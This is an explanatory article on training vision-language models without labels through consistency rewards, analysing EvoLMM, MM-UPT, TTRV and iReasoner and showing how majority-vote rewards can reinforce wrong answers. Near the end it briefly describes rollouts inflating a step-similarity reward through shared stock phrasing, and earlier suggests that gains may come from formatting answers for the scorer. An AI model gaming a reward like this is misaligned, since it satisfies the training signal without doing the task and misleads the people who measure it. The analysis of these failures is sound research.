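# Self-evolving vision-language models trained without external labels: how consistency rewards can reinforce errors, and what checks exist

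## What it means for a vision-language model to train itself

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a bar chart and a question about it, a VLM writes an answer, often after several lines of reasoning. Some papers call it a large multimodal model. Developers first train a VLM on very large collections of images and text, then improve it by training it on questions whose correct answers somebody has supplied. Images without answers are nearly free, but the answers are expensive, and they are scarcest for problems that take several steps of reasoning about a picture.

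Self-evolving training is an attempt to run that later round on the images alone. The model produces its own training signal, and often its own questions too. Because there is no answer key, most of these methods have the model answer the same question several times and reward the answers that agree. Answers that agree are often correct, but when they are wrong, the training makes the wrong answer more probable.

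### One training cycle

Suppose the training program picks an unlabeled image of a bar chart. The model, acting as questioner, writes the question "How many bars rise above 50?" The same model, acting as solver, then answers it eight times. Each sampled response, including its reasoning and final answer, is called a rollout. The rollouts differ because a language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and draws each token from a weighted list of possibilities, so an unusual early draw can change the reasoning that follows. Say five rollouts end in 4, two in 3 and one in 5.

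A short program extracts the eight final answers and counts how often each occurs. The most frequent answer, 4, becomes the pseudo-label, an answer from the model itself that stands in for the true one. The five rollouts that end in 4 get a reward of 1, and the other three get 0. The training algorithm then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that responses like the five rewarded ones become slightly more probable and responses like the other three slightly less. This repeats with new images for hundreds or thousands of steps.

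No step checks the answer against the chart. If the chart actually has three bars above 50, the update has made the correct answer less likely.

*Semantic Voting* (2025) points out that majority voting works only where a program can count answers by matching them exactly, as in arithmetic or multiple choice. This probably helps explain why so many VLM experiments use charts and geometry diagrams.

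When the model writes its own questions, the questioner also needs a reward. Designers usually tie it to how much the solver's answers disagree, so that the questions are neither too easy nor too hard. *RISE* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the common schedule, in which designers update the questioner against the current solver, have it write a batch of questions, pseudo-label them by majority vote, and train the solver on the result.

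### Reinforcement learning on text

In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce a given text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own response, a reward function scores it with a number, and the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of the response's tokens accordingly. The number doesn't indicate which sentences of the reasoning were good or bad, so the simplest version of the algorithm applies the same reward to every token.

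A raw reward is hard to use by itself, because a reward of 1 means little on a question the model always gets and a great deal on one it rarely gets. Algorithms therefore compare each reward with a baseline. One widely used method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network about as large as the first to predict the reward it should expect. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed that second network. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of G responses to the same question and uses the group's own average as the baseline. The advantage of response i, the quantity that decides how hard the update pushes and in which direction, is

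A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is the reward of response i and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

For the bar chart, the eight rewards are five 1s and three 0s, with a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.48. Each rollout that ended in 4 gets an advantage of about +0.77, and each of the others gets about −1.29. The advantages in a group always sum to zero.

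If all eight rollouts agree, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Each rollout in a weak plurality is reinforced more strongly than each rollout in a solid majority. If only two of eight rollouts agree and the other six scatter, those two each get an advantage of about +1.73, more than twice what each matching rollout gets when five agree, although two matching answers are much weaker evidence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO also needs many samples per question because it measures each response only against the others for that question. Shao and colleagues drew 64 samples per question.

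The formula works the same way whatever the source of the rewards. In *DeepSeekMath*, a separately trained reward model supplied them. Self-evolving training gets them from the vote instead and keeps the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

Some systems use REINFORCE, an older and simpler method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It scales the update for each response by the reward minus a baseline, which the designer chooses. *EvoLMM* (Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) uses a running average of recent rewards. When all five sampled answers to a question are identical, the reward produces no update under GRPO, but with a running average it will usually exceed the baseline, so training makes that answer even more likely.

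Training a model to maximize a reward can also damage abilities that the reward does not measure. The usual protection is a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Researchers keep a frozen copy of the model from before training, compare the two models' next-token probabilities at each step, and subtract a small multiple of the divergence from the training objective. *DeepSeekMath* uses a multiple of 0.04, and *Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.01 in its VLM experiments. The penalty can slow a drift toward a wrong answer, but it cannot supply the right one, because the frozen copy has all the mistakes the model started with.

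Another way to limit the change is to train fewer numbers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix W and train only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For GPT-3, where the matrices can be 12,288 entries wide, they found that B and A could be as thin as one or two entries. At a thickness of two, a matrix that size needs about 49,000 trainable numbers instead of 151 million. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original when training begins. Such adapters suit a two-role system well because one frozen VLM can use one adapter for the questioner and another for the solver, which is how Thawakar and colleagues set theirs up.

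### What "without external labels" covers

External supervision here means any signal from outside the model being trained: human answers, the output of a stronger model, or scores from a separately trained reward model. Training without external labels uses none of these to compute rewards. People still write the prompts and the program that extracts answers, and they choose the images, usually from curated sources. Thawakar and colleagues took about 1,000 images from each of six established benchmarks of charts, diagrams and geometry figures, and *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) kept the images of an existing training set but dropped its questions and answers. In both cases, people had already selected the images as worth asking questions about. Measuring whether the training helped also requires a labeled benchmark.

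The largest human contribution is the starting model. Many of these experiments begin with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM from Alibaba with about seven billion weights, which has already been pretrained on human text and images and fine-tuned on human instructions. Self-evolving training builds on what the model learned from that earlier training. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They call their method a refinement rather than a substitute for supervised training, and advise training on labeled data first.

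Papers on these models use "unsupervised" and "self-evolving" for several different training setups, so a comparison between two results means little unless readers know which setup each used.

In the strictest arrangement, the model gets only images and writes both the questions and the answers, so the questions can contain errors as well as the answers. *EvoLMM* and *VisPlay* work this way.

A second arrangement keeps questions that people wrote and withholds the answers. Wei and colleagues mainly used this setting, masking the solutions in standard geometry and visual-mathematics datasets. It is easier than it may sound, since a textbook or exam question almost always has a definite answer, and its author had a reason to pair it with that figure. In one variant, the model wrote new questions after reading an original image, its question and its true answer, so labels shaped the questions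 even though none entered the reward.

Outside tools or other models may also build the task. Vision-Zero, a 2025 system, trains a VLM on a game in which one player, the spy, has a slightly different picture from the others, who must identify the spy. The program assigns the pictures, so the spy's identity is known and part of the reward is based on it. Making the picture pairs takes rendering software or image editing with commercial models such as GPT-4o and Gemini. Thawakar and colleagues count that as external supervision and mark Vision-Zero that way in their results. *When Models Judge Themselves* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists the same system under unsupervised self-evolution. Both descriptions are defensible because no person labeled the pairs, but the knowledge of what differs between the two pictures came from outside the model.

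The last approach is ordinary training on true answers, either by imitating worked solutions or by reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the answer key. It serves as the baseline for comparison. Wu and colleagues, like Wei and colleagues before them, trained the same starting model on the same datasets with and without the answers, which isolates the effect of the labels.

### From voting to training

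Agreement among a model's answers was first used to improve the accuracy of models that had already been trained. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 reasoned answers to each question and kept the most common one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 to 74.4 percent without further training. They hypothesized that many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to scatter across different answers. Voting also helped identify correct answers when the model's own probabilities were of little use. PaLM assigned nearly equal probability, adjusted for length, to its correct and incorrect solutions, so weighting the votes by probability gained almost nothing over simple counting.

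Later that year Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, used the majority vote to select training data. They sampled 32 solutions per question, discarded those that did not reach the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. Accuracy on GSM8K, measured with voting both before and after fine-tuning, rose from 74.4 to 82.1 percent. They noted that the most consistent answer is "not necessarily a correct answer", but relied on their observation that wrong majority answers tended to have fewer solutions behind them and so contributed less to the training set.

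Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced reinforcement learning to this work in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning. They applied the reward from the bar-chart example, 1 for matching the majority and 0 otherwise, to text-only problems, and trained directly on the benchmark questions with the answers removed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion weights, rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the AIME 2024 competition problems but fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. Unlike the earlier work, *TTRL* repeats the vote throughout training, so the pseudo-labels change as the model does.

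In May 2025, only weeks after the text-only work, Wei and colleagues applied majority voting and GRPO to a VLM. Over the following months, text-only systems such as R-Zero added a questioner trained to write problems near the limit of the solver's ability. In November, *EvoLMM* and *VisPlay* applied this design to unlabeled images.

Every vote comes from the same weights, and counting votes adds no new fact about the image, so it is not obvious why training on the majority answer should work. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives a condition under which it should. At each round, the majority answer has to be better than a typical single answer, which leaves a gap for training to close. Improvement can continue even after single answers become as accurate as the original vote. In Zuo and colleagues' experiments on a set of competition problems, the average accuracy of a small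 model's single answers finished more than 20 points above that of its original majority vote.

A year later, Zuo was joint first author of a much less optimistic paper. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that all rewards a model derives from its own outputs end up sharpening its existing preferences, which helps where its initial confidence tracks correctness and does harm where it does not. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) described the field as still lacking a formal account of when pseudo-labels are reliable. What a model can learn from agreeing with itself is therefore still an open question, and it is harder to answer for a vision-language model than for a text-only one because the model must also read the image correctly.

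## Rewarding agreement on the final answer

The most common way to reward a model for agreeing with itself is to compare only its final answers, not the reasoning before them. The majority vote in the bar-chart example gives a rollout a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most frequent one and 0 otherwise. A continuous reward gives every rollout some credit, which increases with the number of rollouts that share its answer.

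### The majority vote

Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen table with one mug and a sugar bowl that looks like another mug. Asked "How many mugs are on the table?", the model produces five rollouts, three ending in 2 and two ending in 1. The correct answer is 1, but the majority vote picks 2, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.6 and their population standard deviation (dividing by five) is about 0.49. GRPO therefore gives each rollout ending in 2 an advantage of about +0.82 and each rollout ending in 1 an advantage of about −1.22. The update makes the wrong count more probable. It also pushes each correct rollout down harder than it pushes each wrong one up, because there are fewer correct rollouts and the advantages must sum to zero.

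MM-UPT, the method of Wei and colleagues, combines the majority vote with GRPO and adds very little else. Training changes all the weights, including those in the part of the network that processes the image. The questions came from three datasets: Geometry3K (about 2,100 multiple-choice geometry questions), GeoQA (about 8,000 fill-in questions) and MMR1 (7,000 questions of both types, on charts as well as geometry).

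On four benchmarks of visual mathematics, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 49.5 percent before training. It averaged 51.2 after training on Geometry3K, 52.0 after GeoQA and 53.2 after MMR1. Each average was no more than two points below the one from training on the same dataset with its answers. The best single result was on MathVista, a mixed set of 1,000 problems, where training on MMR1 raised the score from 66.3 to 72.9 percent. Training on Geometry3K lowered the score on MathVerse, a benchmark of problems with diagrams, by more than a point. The paper also reports a gain of 2.7 points for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The real gain is 1.7, because the paper gives that model's starting average as 39.0 when the four scores beside it average 40.0.

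Wei and colleagues explain the gains with a simple calculation. If a question has two possible answers and each rollout is right with probability 0.7, more than half of ten independent rollouts will be right about 85 percent of the time, so the majority vote is more reliable than a single answer. When each rollout is right less than half the time, the vote is less reliable than a single answer, and they say this is why they chose datasets that were not especially hard. The calculation's assumption of independence is also generous, because all the rollouts come from one model looking at one picture. If a sugar bowl in that picture leads one rollout to a wrong answer, it will probably do the same to others.

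How the training uses the vote also matters. Wei and colleagues tried Huang and colleagues' 2022 method on the same data, fine-tuning the model to imitate the solutions that reached the majority answer. The average barely changed, finishing between 49.7 and 50.0. Imitation only raises the probability of majority solutions, while GRPO also lowers the probability of the others and takes a new vote as the model changes. These differences probably account for most of the gap between the two methods' results, although the paper doesn't separate their effects.

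During the MMR1 run, the average reward rose steadily, the answers became less varied, and benchmark accuracy rose. Only the rise in accuracy is evidence of learning, because training for agreement should produce more agreement whether or not the answers are right.

### A reward that grows with agreement

Thawakar and colleagues based EvoLMM on a text-only system. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model a single prompt naming a topic, had it write and solve its own problems, and rewarded the solver for answers that matched its most common answer. Accuracy rose from 79 to 95 percent on three-digit multiplication and from 44 to 60 percent on linear equations. A control run that rewarded only format reached 55 percent on the equations, so the majority vote may account for only about a third of that gain.

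When Thawakar and colleagues applied this scheme to images, they found the reward too sparse. They report that early in training, the solver's answers about a picture vary so much that many updates carry no reward, and learning becomes unstable. In one of their examples, from step 200, the question about a bar chart was "Count the shapes," and the solver's five answers were 2, D, Yes, C and 2.

Their replacement pays each rollout according to its answer's share of the group:

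r_i = p_i^0.7 × (1 − 0.10 × max(0, (w_i − 6) / 6))

Here r_i is the reward for rollout i, p_i is the fraction of the five rollouts that gave the same answer as rollout i, and w_i is the number of words in the response before its final answer. Ignoring length, an answer that appears once in five rollouts gets about 0.32, and answers that appear two, three, four or five times get about 0.53, 0.70, 0.86 and 1.

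In the mug example, each rollout with the answer 2 gets about 0.70 before the length penalty, and each with the answer 1 gets about 0.53. The wrong answer, 2, still earns more. The correct answer now earns something, but the reward adds no information about the photograph beyond what was in the vote.

An exponent of 0.7 widens differences only between shares below about 0.3 and narrows them above that, although Thawakar and colleagues say that lower values accentuate differences in the middle of the range. The gap between two matching answers and three, for example, shrinks from 0.20 to 0.17.

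The length penalty can have a larger effect. A response with six or fewer words before its answer loses no reward, one with 36 words loses half, and one with 66 loses all of it. Above 66 words, the formula as printed gives a negative value. If the three rollouts that miscounted the mugs each used more than about 21 words, and the two correct ones used six or fewer, the correct answer would get a higher reward, but only because it was shorter. Six words is an odd target for a method meant to improve multi-step reasoning.

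### What the continuous reward changes

Under the definition that Wei and colleagues use, some answer always has the most votes, so at least one rollout always gets a reward of 1. In the bar-chart example, the two rollouts that said 2 would get the full reward, although two matches in five on a vague question mean very little. The problem with the vote is thus that its reward is unreliable, rather than sparse. Rewards can vanish altogether only if a match is required for any reward, which is how Thawakar and colleagues describe their version. Even then, the continuous reward doesn't add much when all five answers differ, because each gets the same 0.32 and there is no reason to prefer any of them.

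The training algorithm matters at least as much as the reward. For the mugs, GRPO turns 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.53 and 0.53 into the same advantages as 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The same happens whenever a group contains only two different rewards. If responses do not differ in length, the continuous reward changes a GRPO update only when it gives different values to answers that the vote would score the same. In the earlier bar chart with eight rollouts, five said 4, two said 3 and one said 5. Rewarding each rollout with its plain share gives these answers advantages of about +0.76, −1.07 and −1.68, while the vote gives +0.77 to the majority and −1.29 to the rest. The runner-up, which was the correct answer if the chart had three tall bars, is therefore penalized a little less than under the vote, and the lone answer is penalized more.

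REINFORCE with EvoLMM's running-average baseline preserves differences in reward size. If the running average is 0.60, each rollout with the wrong answer, 2 mugs, is pushed up by 0.10, and each with the correct answer, 1 mug, is pushed down by 0.07. If the average is 0.50, both are pushed up, the wrong answer by 0.20 and the correct one by 0.03. An answer shared by four rollouts in five also gets a stronger push than one shared by three, which is sensible, whereas GRPO with a vote-based reward gives it a weaker push. This seems a better argument for the continuous reward than sparsity is. But whatever the baseline, the push for the wrong count is still 0.17 higher than for the correct one.

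### EvoLMM's results

Thawakar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 6,000 unlabeled images for 6,000 steps, with five rollouts per question. They updated the solver at every step and the questioner at every fifth step. The questioner's reward favored questions that produced moderate disagreement among the answers.

The table gives accuracy in percent on the eight benchmarks. The last column is for a version that uses the continuous reward but trains all the model's weights instead of the two LoRA adapters.

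| Benchmark | Before training | Majority vote, adapters | Continuous reward, adapters | Continuous reward, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 84.0 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 84.2 |
| MathVista | 68.5 | 68.9 | 70.5 | 68.4 |
| MathVision | 23.9 | 22.5 | 24.8 | 23.4 |
| MathVerse | 43.8 | 42.1 | 44.9 | 43.8 |
| InfographicVQA | 80.4 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 80.4 |
| AI2D | 82.6 | 82.2 | 83.4 | 82.6 |
| ScienceQA | 88.3 | 88.0 | 89.5 | 88.1 |
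| MMMU | 51.1 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 51.2 |

The continuous reward improved every score, by 1.3 points on average, but only ChartQA (questions about charts) and MathVista gained two points or more. Training with the majority vote lowered the model's score on five of the eight tests. Some training images came from the ChartQA, AI2D and InfographicVQA collections, but familiarity with the type of picture can't fully explain the gains, because AI2D and InfographicVQA improved least.

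These differences are modest. Two points on a 1,000-question test such as MathVista is about 20 questions, and the table has one score per setting, with no spread over repeated runs. The amount of training is also unclear, because the main text gives a batch size of 1, which would mean roughly one pass through the images, while the supplement gives a batch size of 128 and a learning rate ten times higher.

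Training all the weights was little better than no training. Thawakar and colleagues attribute this to the solver overfitting its early biases and the questioner asking repetitive questions. Adapters may help simply because they limit how much the model can change for the worse. That would fit with the rest of the method, whose only check on harmful changes is a penalty for drifting from the original model.

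The paper recommends four to six rollouts. With three, the estimate of each answer's share was too noisy. With eight, the gains tailed off and the solver tended toward overconfidence. With twelve, the solver's answers became nearly identical, which removed the disagreement that the questioner's reward depends on.

Thawakar and colleagues repeated the experiment on other models and report gains on all of them. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL rose from 88.2 to 91.0 on ChartQA. InternVL3-8B, Gemma3-12B and Llama-3.2-11B each gained exactly 2.00 points on MathVista, 1.08 on MathVision, 1.30 on MathVerse and 0.99 on MMMU, although they started from quite different scores. Separate training runs on unrelated models would hardly ever agree to the second decimal on four benchmarks. Thawakar and colleagues don't comment on the coincidence, and until somebody explains it, the results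 for these three models are weak evidence that the method transfers to other models.

### Do other experiments favor the continuous reward?

A month before EvoLMM, *TTRV* (Singh, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) rewarded each of a VLM's rollouts by the share of rollouts that gave the same answer. It trained with GRPO on 20 unlabeled test examples per dataset and added a bonus for groups whose answers were less varied. On InternVL2.5-4B, a majority-vote reward left the model below its starting score on four of five benchmarks, by as much as four points on the diagram questions of AI2D. The share reward alone kept the model within two points of its starting score on all five, sometimes above and sometimes below. Combining the share reward with the bonus raised the score on all five, by 9.5 points on AI2D and by 0.9 to 3.8 on the others.

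This mildly supports the share and appears to strongly support the bonus, but by the paper's own formulas, the bonus should have no effect. It depends on the group's answers as a whole, so every rollout in a group gets the same bonus, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. Its apparent effect must therefore come from an implementation detail that the formulas leave out, or from variation between runs.

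Some of the larger gains in *TTRV* also start from surprisingly low scores. Singh and colleagues measured InternVL3-8B at 31.0 percent on AI2D before training and 53.9 percent after. Thawakar and colleagues measured the instruction-tuned version of that model at 83.2 percent with no extra training. The gap between 31.0 and 83.2 most likely comes from differences in prompting or answer extraction. If so, part of the improvement in *TTRV* may come from the model learning to format its answers so that the scoring program could read them.

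Wu and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on the MMR1 questions, using eight rollouts each, and averaged the scores on two mathematics benchmarks. Using the plain share as the reward gained 0.2 points over the untrained model, while using the majority vote gained 1.8. They suggest that all-or-nothing labels give the update a clearer direction, at least early on. They also tested EvoLMM on five benchmarks, where it averaged 35.2 percent, compared with 34.6 for the untrained model. MM-UPT scored between 35.4 and 36.1, depending on the dataset, and took less than half as long to train as EvoLMM.

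The three comparisons differ in too many ways to settle the matter. Wu and colleagues used questions written by people, many of them multiple choice. With four options, at least two of any five rollouts must match, so a group can't consist entirely of the scattered answers that caused problems in EvoLMM. But self-written questions can't fully explain why majority voting did poorly in EvoLMM. Wei and colleagues also had the untrained model write questions from the images alone, then trained on them by majority vote, and reached averages of 52.2 to 52.7, about as good as with the original questions. They wrote those questions once, before training, whereas EvoLMM's questioner keeps changing along with the solver. None of these papers tests both rewards under both GRPO and REINFORCE, which would be the direct test. For now, it seems fair to say that the continuous reward helped in EvoLMM's setup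 but hasn't been shown to be better in general.

### Models that also generate images

In June 2026, a team that included most of the EvoLMM researchers extended the approach to models that both answer questions about images and generate images from text. *Ask, Solve, Generate* (Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2026) added a third role, the generator, with its own adapter on the frozen model. The team trained on 10,000 unlabeled images for about 10,000 steps, alternating three steps of question answering with two of image generation.

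The solver's reward returned to something close to a majority vote. The program puts each question to the solver in seven wordings with the same meaning, instead of sampling five answers to identical text, and rewards agreement with the most common answer. It also penalizes long-winded or uninformative answers. Unlike repeated sampling, rewording tests whether an answer survives a change of phrasing. However, the photograph is the same in all seven cases, so a solver that mistakes a sugar bowl for a mug can give the same wrong answer every time.

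Unanimous votes also cause a problem for the questioner, because they make all such questions look equally easy. The method therefore also measures how uncertain the solver was while writing its answer. It takes the next-token probabilities for the first five tokens of the answer, finds the token where they were most spread out, and ranks that spread against recent questions. A question on which all seven answers agree can still count as difficult if its spread ranks high.

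To train the generator, the solver first writes a caption for a real image, and the generator draws new images from the caption. The solver then answers the same questions about the real image and each new one. Most of the generator's reward comes from matching answers. A smaller part depends on how well the new image and its caption fit the original caption, and a separate frozen network that compares images and text sometimes measures this fit. The paper lists its external supervision as "None" because nobody trained that network as a judge for this task, although strictly the network's scores come from outside the model.

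Thawkar and colleagues applied the method to three models with different designs. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, BLIP3o-8B rose from 50.6 to 52.8 percent, BAGEL from 55.3 to 58.8 and VARGPT-v1.1 from 48.6 to 51.6. All three gained three points on GenEval, which checks whether generated images contain the requested objects, colors and positions. As in EvoLMM, training all the weights worked poorly, and BLIP3o-8B ended at 50.2 on MMMU, slightly below where it started.

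Further runs on BLIP3o-8B suggest that agreement accounted for only part of this gain. The MMMU score was 51.0 without the measure of token uncertainty, 51.5 with that measure but without the agreement signal, and 52.0 with repeated sampling in place of the seven wordings. These differences are small, but they indicate that choosing informative questions mattered at least as much as measuring agreement.

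The paper concludes that "supervision is bounded by Solver quality", and this limit also affects the generator's rewards. If the solver miscounts the one mug in the photograph as two, its caption will probably mention two mugs, and its reference answer to the counting question will be 2. A generated image with two mugs then gets a higher reward than an image with one.

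## Rewarding agreement between reasoning steps

Suppose the bar chart in the earlier example does have four bars above 50. In one rollout, the model reads every bar correctly and counts four. In another, it misreads a bar at 45 as 55, overlooks one at 60, and also counts four. Both answers match the majority, so both rollouts earn the same reward (apart from any adjustment for length), and training makes the misreadings more likely along with the correct readings.

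Even training with real labels can reward faulty reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a VLM that answered a multiple-choice physics question about magnets correctly, even though it mistook two facing south poles for a north and a south pole attracting each other. That response would get full reward if graded only against an answer key. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a VLM rewarded only for correct final answers got better at answering, but a measure of its reasoning reliability peaked at about 51 percent within the first 30 training steps and fell to about 47 percent by step 140.

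Sunil, Venmathimaran and Kavitha (2026) try to fix the problem without labels. Their method, iReasoner, keeps EvoLMM's questioner, solver and continuous answer reward. It adds a step-agreement reward, which is higher when a rollout's reasoning resembles that of other rollouts with the same answer.

### How iReasoner computes the reward

The solver answers each question N = 5 times and writes its reasoning as numbered steps. A program finds the most frequent answer and forms a majority group, G, from the rollouts that gave it. It then splits the reasoning into at most eight steps.

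To compare steps, the program turns each one into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A language model stores one vector for every token in its vocabulary and looks these up before it processes any text. iReasoner averages the vectors of all the tokens in a step and scales the result to length 1. Call this e_ij for step j of rollout i. At each position, the program then averages the majority group's vectors to get a prototype:

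μ_j = (1 / |G_j|) × Σ e_ij, summed over the rollouts i in G_j

Here G_j contains the members of the majority group that have a step j, and |G_j| is how many there are. The score for a step is the cosine similarity between its vector and the prototype. This is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The step reward for the whole rollout is

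s_i = (|G| / N)^γ × Σ_j w_j cos(e_ij, μ_j)

The weights w_j get smaller with each position, because the model usually describes the image in its early steps. The factor in front, with an exponent γ that the designer chooses, reduces the reward when few rollouts share the majority answer. Finally, the program mixes the step reward with the answer reward a_i:

r_i = (1 − λ) a_i + λ s_i

The weight λ starts at 0 and rises to 0.7 during training, so the early updates depend on answer agreement alone.

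As written, the sum over steps grows with each additional step that has a positive similarity, so a rollout can get a higher reward just by having more steps. The result is still one number per rollout, so a false step in an otherwise typical rollout slightly weakens the reinforcement of every step, true or false, by the same amount.

### What the step reward adds

Sunil and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 2,500 steps on 2,500 unlabeled images of charts, diagrams, infographics and geometry figures. Like Thawakar and colleagues, they trained two adapters on a frozen model. The run took about 35 hours on eight GPUs. The table gives accuracy in percent with each reward alone and with both.

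| Benchmark | Before training | Step agreement only | Answer agreement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfographicVQA | 80.44 | 80.61 | 81.12 | 81.56 |
| AI2D | 82.61 | 82.69 | 83.36 | 83.89 |
| ScienceQA | 88.30 | 88.44 | 89.41 | 89.92 |
| MMMU | 51.11 | 50.98 | 51.92 | 52.37 |
| ChartQA | 84.00 | 84.38 | 86.64 | 85.78 |
| MathVista | 68.47 | 68.73 | 70.41 | 69.74 |
| MathVision | 23.91 | 24.18 | 24.62 | 25.29 |
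| MathVerse | 43.78 | 43.87 | 44.71 | 45.91 |

The full method raised every score, by 1.5 points on average and by 2.1 on MathVerse. Most of the gain came from answer agreement, which alone raised the average by 1.2 points, while step agreement alone raised it by less than 0.2. Adding step agreement to answer agreement raised the average by about 0.3. It helped most on MathVerse but made the results worse on ChartQA and MathVista. Sunil and colleagues suggest that the answer is already a good signal when answers are short and easy to verify, and that the steps matter more when many lines of reasoning lead to the same answer.

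The iReasoner paper reports no repeated runs or error bars, though, and most of these differences are under one point. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, trained a text-only model, Qwen3-8B-Base, five times by majority vote, changing only the random seed used to sample rollouts. The standard deviation across runs averaged 0.69 points per benchmark. If iReasoner's runs vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about one point. Only one of the eight differences between the last two columns, the 1.20 on MathVerse, is larger than that. This estimate is rough because training small adapters on a VLM may well be less variable. An appendix to *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies a different reinforcement learning problem, also warns that single-run comparisons of rewards can mislead.

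Sunil and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The average fell by 0.7 points without the gradual increase in λ, by 0.5 without the factor for group size, and by 0.3 without the extra weight on early steps. Each of these versions averaged slightly below answer agreement alone, so the step reward helped only when all three parts were in place. Across eight benchmarks and nine variants, including the runs with different step limits and reward settings, all 72 scores are lower than the full method's, often by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. This is oddly regular, because normal variation between training runs would probably have reversed a few of these differences.

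Adding step agreement to a majority-vote reward raised the average by 0.9 points, three times as much as adding it to the continuous reward. Sunil and colleagues conclude that step agreement needs a continuous reward to be effective, because the combination with the vote had a lower final score. But that score was lower because the majority-vote reward started at 65.0 percent, compared with 66.5 percent for the continuous reward.

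iReasoner improved the 3-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model too, by 0.9 and 1.7 points on average. Neither experiment included a run with answer agreement alone, so it isn't clear how much the steps contributed. In another test, the trained 7B model had to answer directly, without writing any reasoning, and it kept about a third of its gain. Sunil and colleagues take this as evidence that the written reasoning does real work and is not just a justification added afterwards. That may be right, but a model trained only on answer agreement might show the same pattern, and they did not test one this way.

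### When the majority is wrong

The prototypes come only from rollouts that gave the majority answer. In the photograph of one mug and a sugar bowl, three of the five rollouts counted two mugs, so the prototype for an early step would be an average of three descriptions of two mugs.

Invented but plausible numbers illustrate the effect. If γ is 1, the weights sum to 1, and each wrong rollout has an average similarity of 0.9, then each wrong rollout's step reward is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. EvoLMM's formula gives an answer reward of 0.70 for the wrong count and 0.53 for the correct one. With λ at 0.7, each wrong rollout earns about 0.59 in total.

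The published description doesn't specify whether rollouts outside the majority group get a step reward, and the total for a correct rollout depends on this. If they don't, each correct rollout earns 0.16, and its disadvantage grows from 0.17 under answer agreement alone to 0.43. If they do, and their similarity to the prototypes is 0.7, each earns 0.45 and the disadvantage shrinks to 0.14. The correct rollouts would then do better only because their steps resemble those of the wrong ones, and a rollout that clearly described the sugar bowl would probably earn less than one that didn't mention it.

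Sunil and colleagues acknowledge that when the majority is confidently wrong, step agreement "may reinforce internally consistent but incorrect reasoning", and they consider it an open question how to prevent this without an external judge. The factor for group size protects against scattered mistakes, which produce small groups, but not against a mistake that every rollout makes. If all five rollouts take the sugar bowl for a mug, the factor is 1, its maximum.

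They also tracked how often the majority answer was correct, and report about 76 percent for the first 1,000 steps, 86 percent for the next 1,000 and 93 percent for the last 500. These figures are hard to interpret because the model wrote the questions itself and Sunil and colleagues don't explain where the true answers came from. Their plots also show that the majority group typically grew to only two or three of the five rollouts, so the last figure would mean that such small groups were nearly always right. Even if the figures are right, the majority was wrong in about 415 of the 2,500 steps, or one in six. The final model correctly answered 87 percent of the questions that the solver had failed during training, but this result depends on the same unexplained answer key.

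### Steps that only sound alike

Another risk is that rollouts can raise their similarity by using the same words, whether or not their reasoning improves. This follows from how iReasoner builds its vectors, but no experiment has tested it.

An average of token vectors ignores word order. "The red bar is taller than the blue bar" and "The blue bar is taller than the red bar" contain the same tokens, so they get the same vector and count as a perfect match, although at most one is true. Replacing "one mug" with "two mugs" in a long sentence changes only two words, so the similarity stays high. A stock opening such as "First, I will examine the image carefully" would match in every rollout, and the first step has the most weight.

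Small groups inflate the score further, because each rollout's own vector is part of the prototype. In a group of two, steps score 0.71 even if their vectors are perpendicular, and a rollout alone in its group always scores 1. Sunil and colleagues avoid this problem when they analyze where rollouts diverge, by leaving each rollout out of the average it is compared with, but the reward formula includes it.

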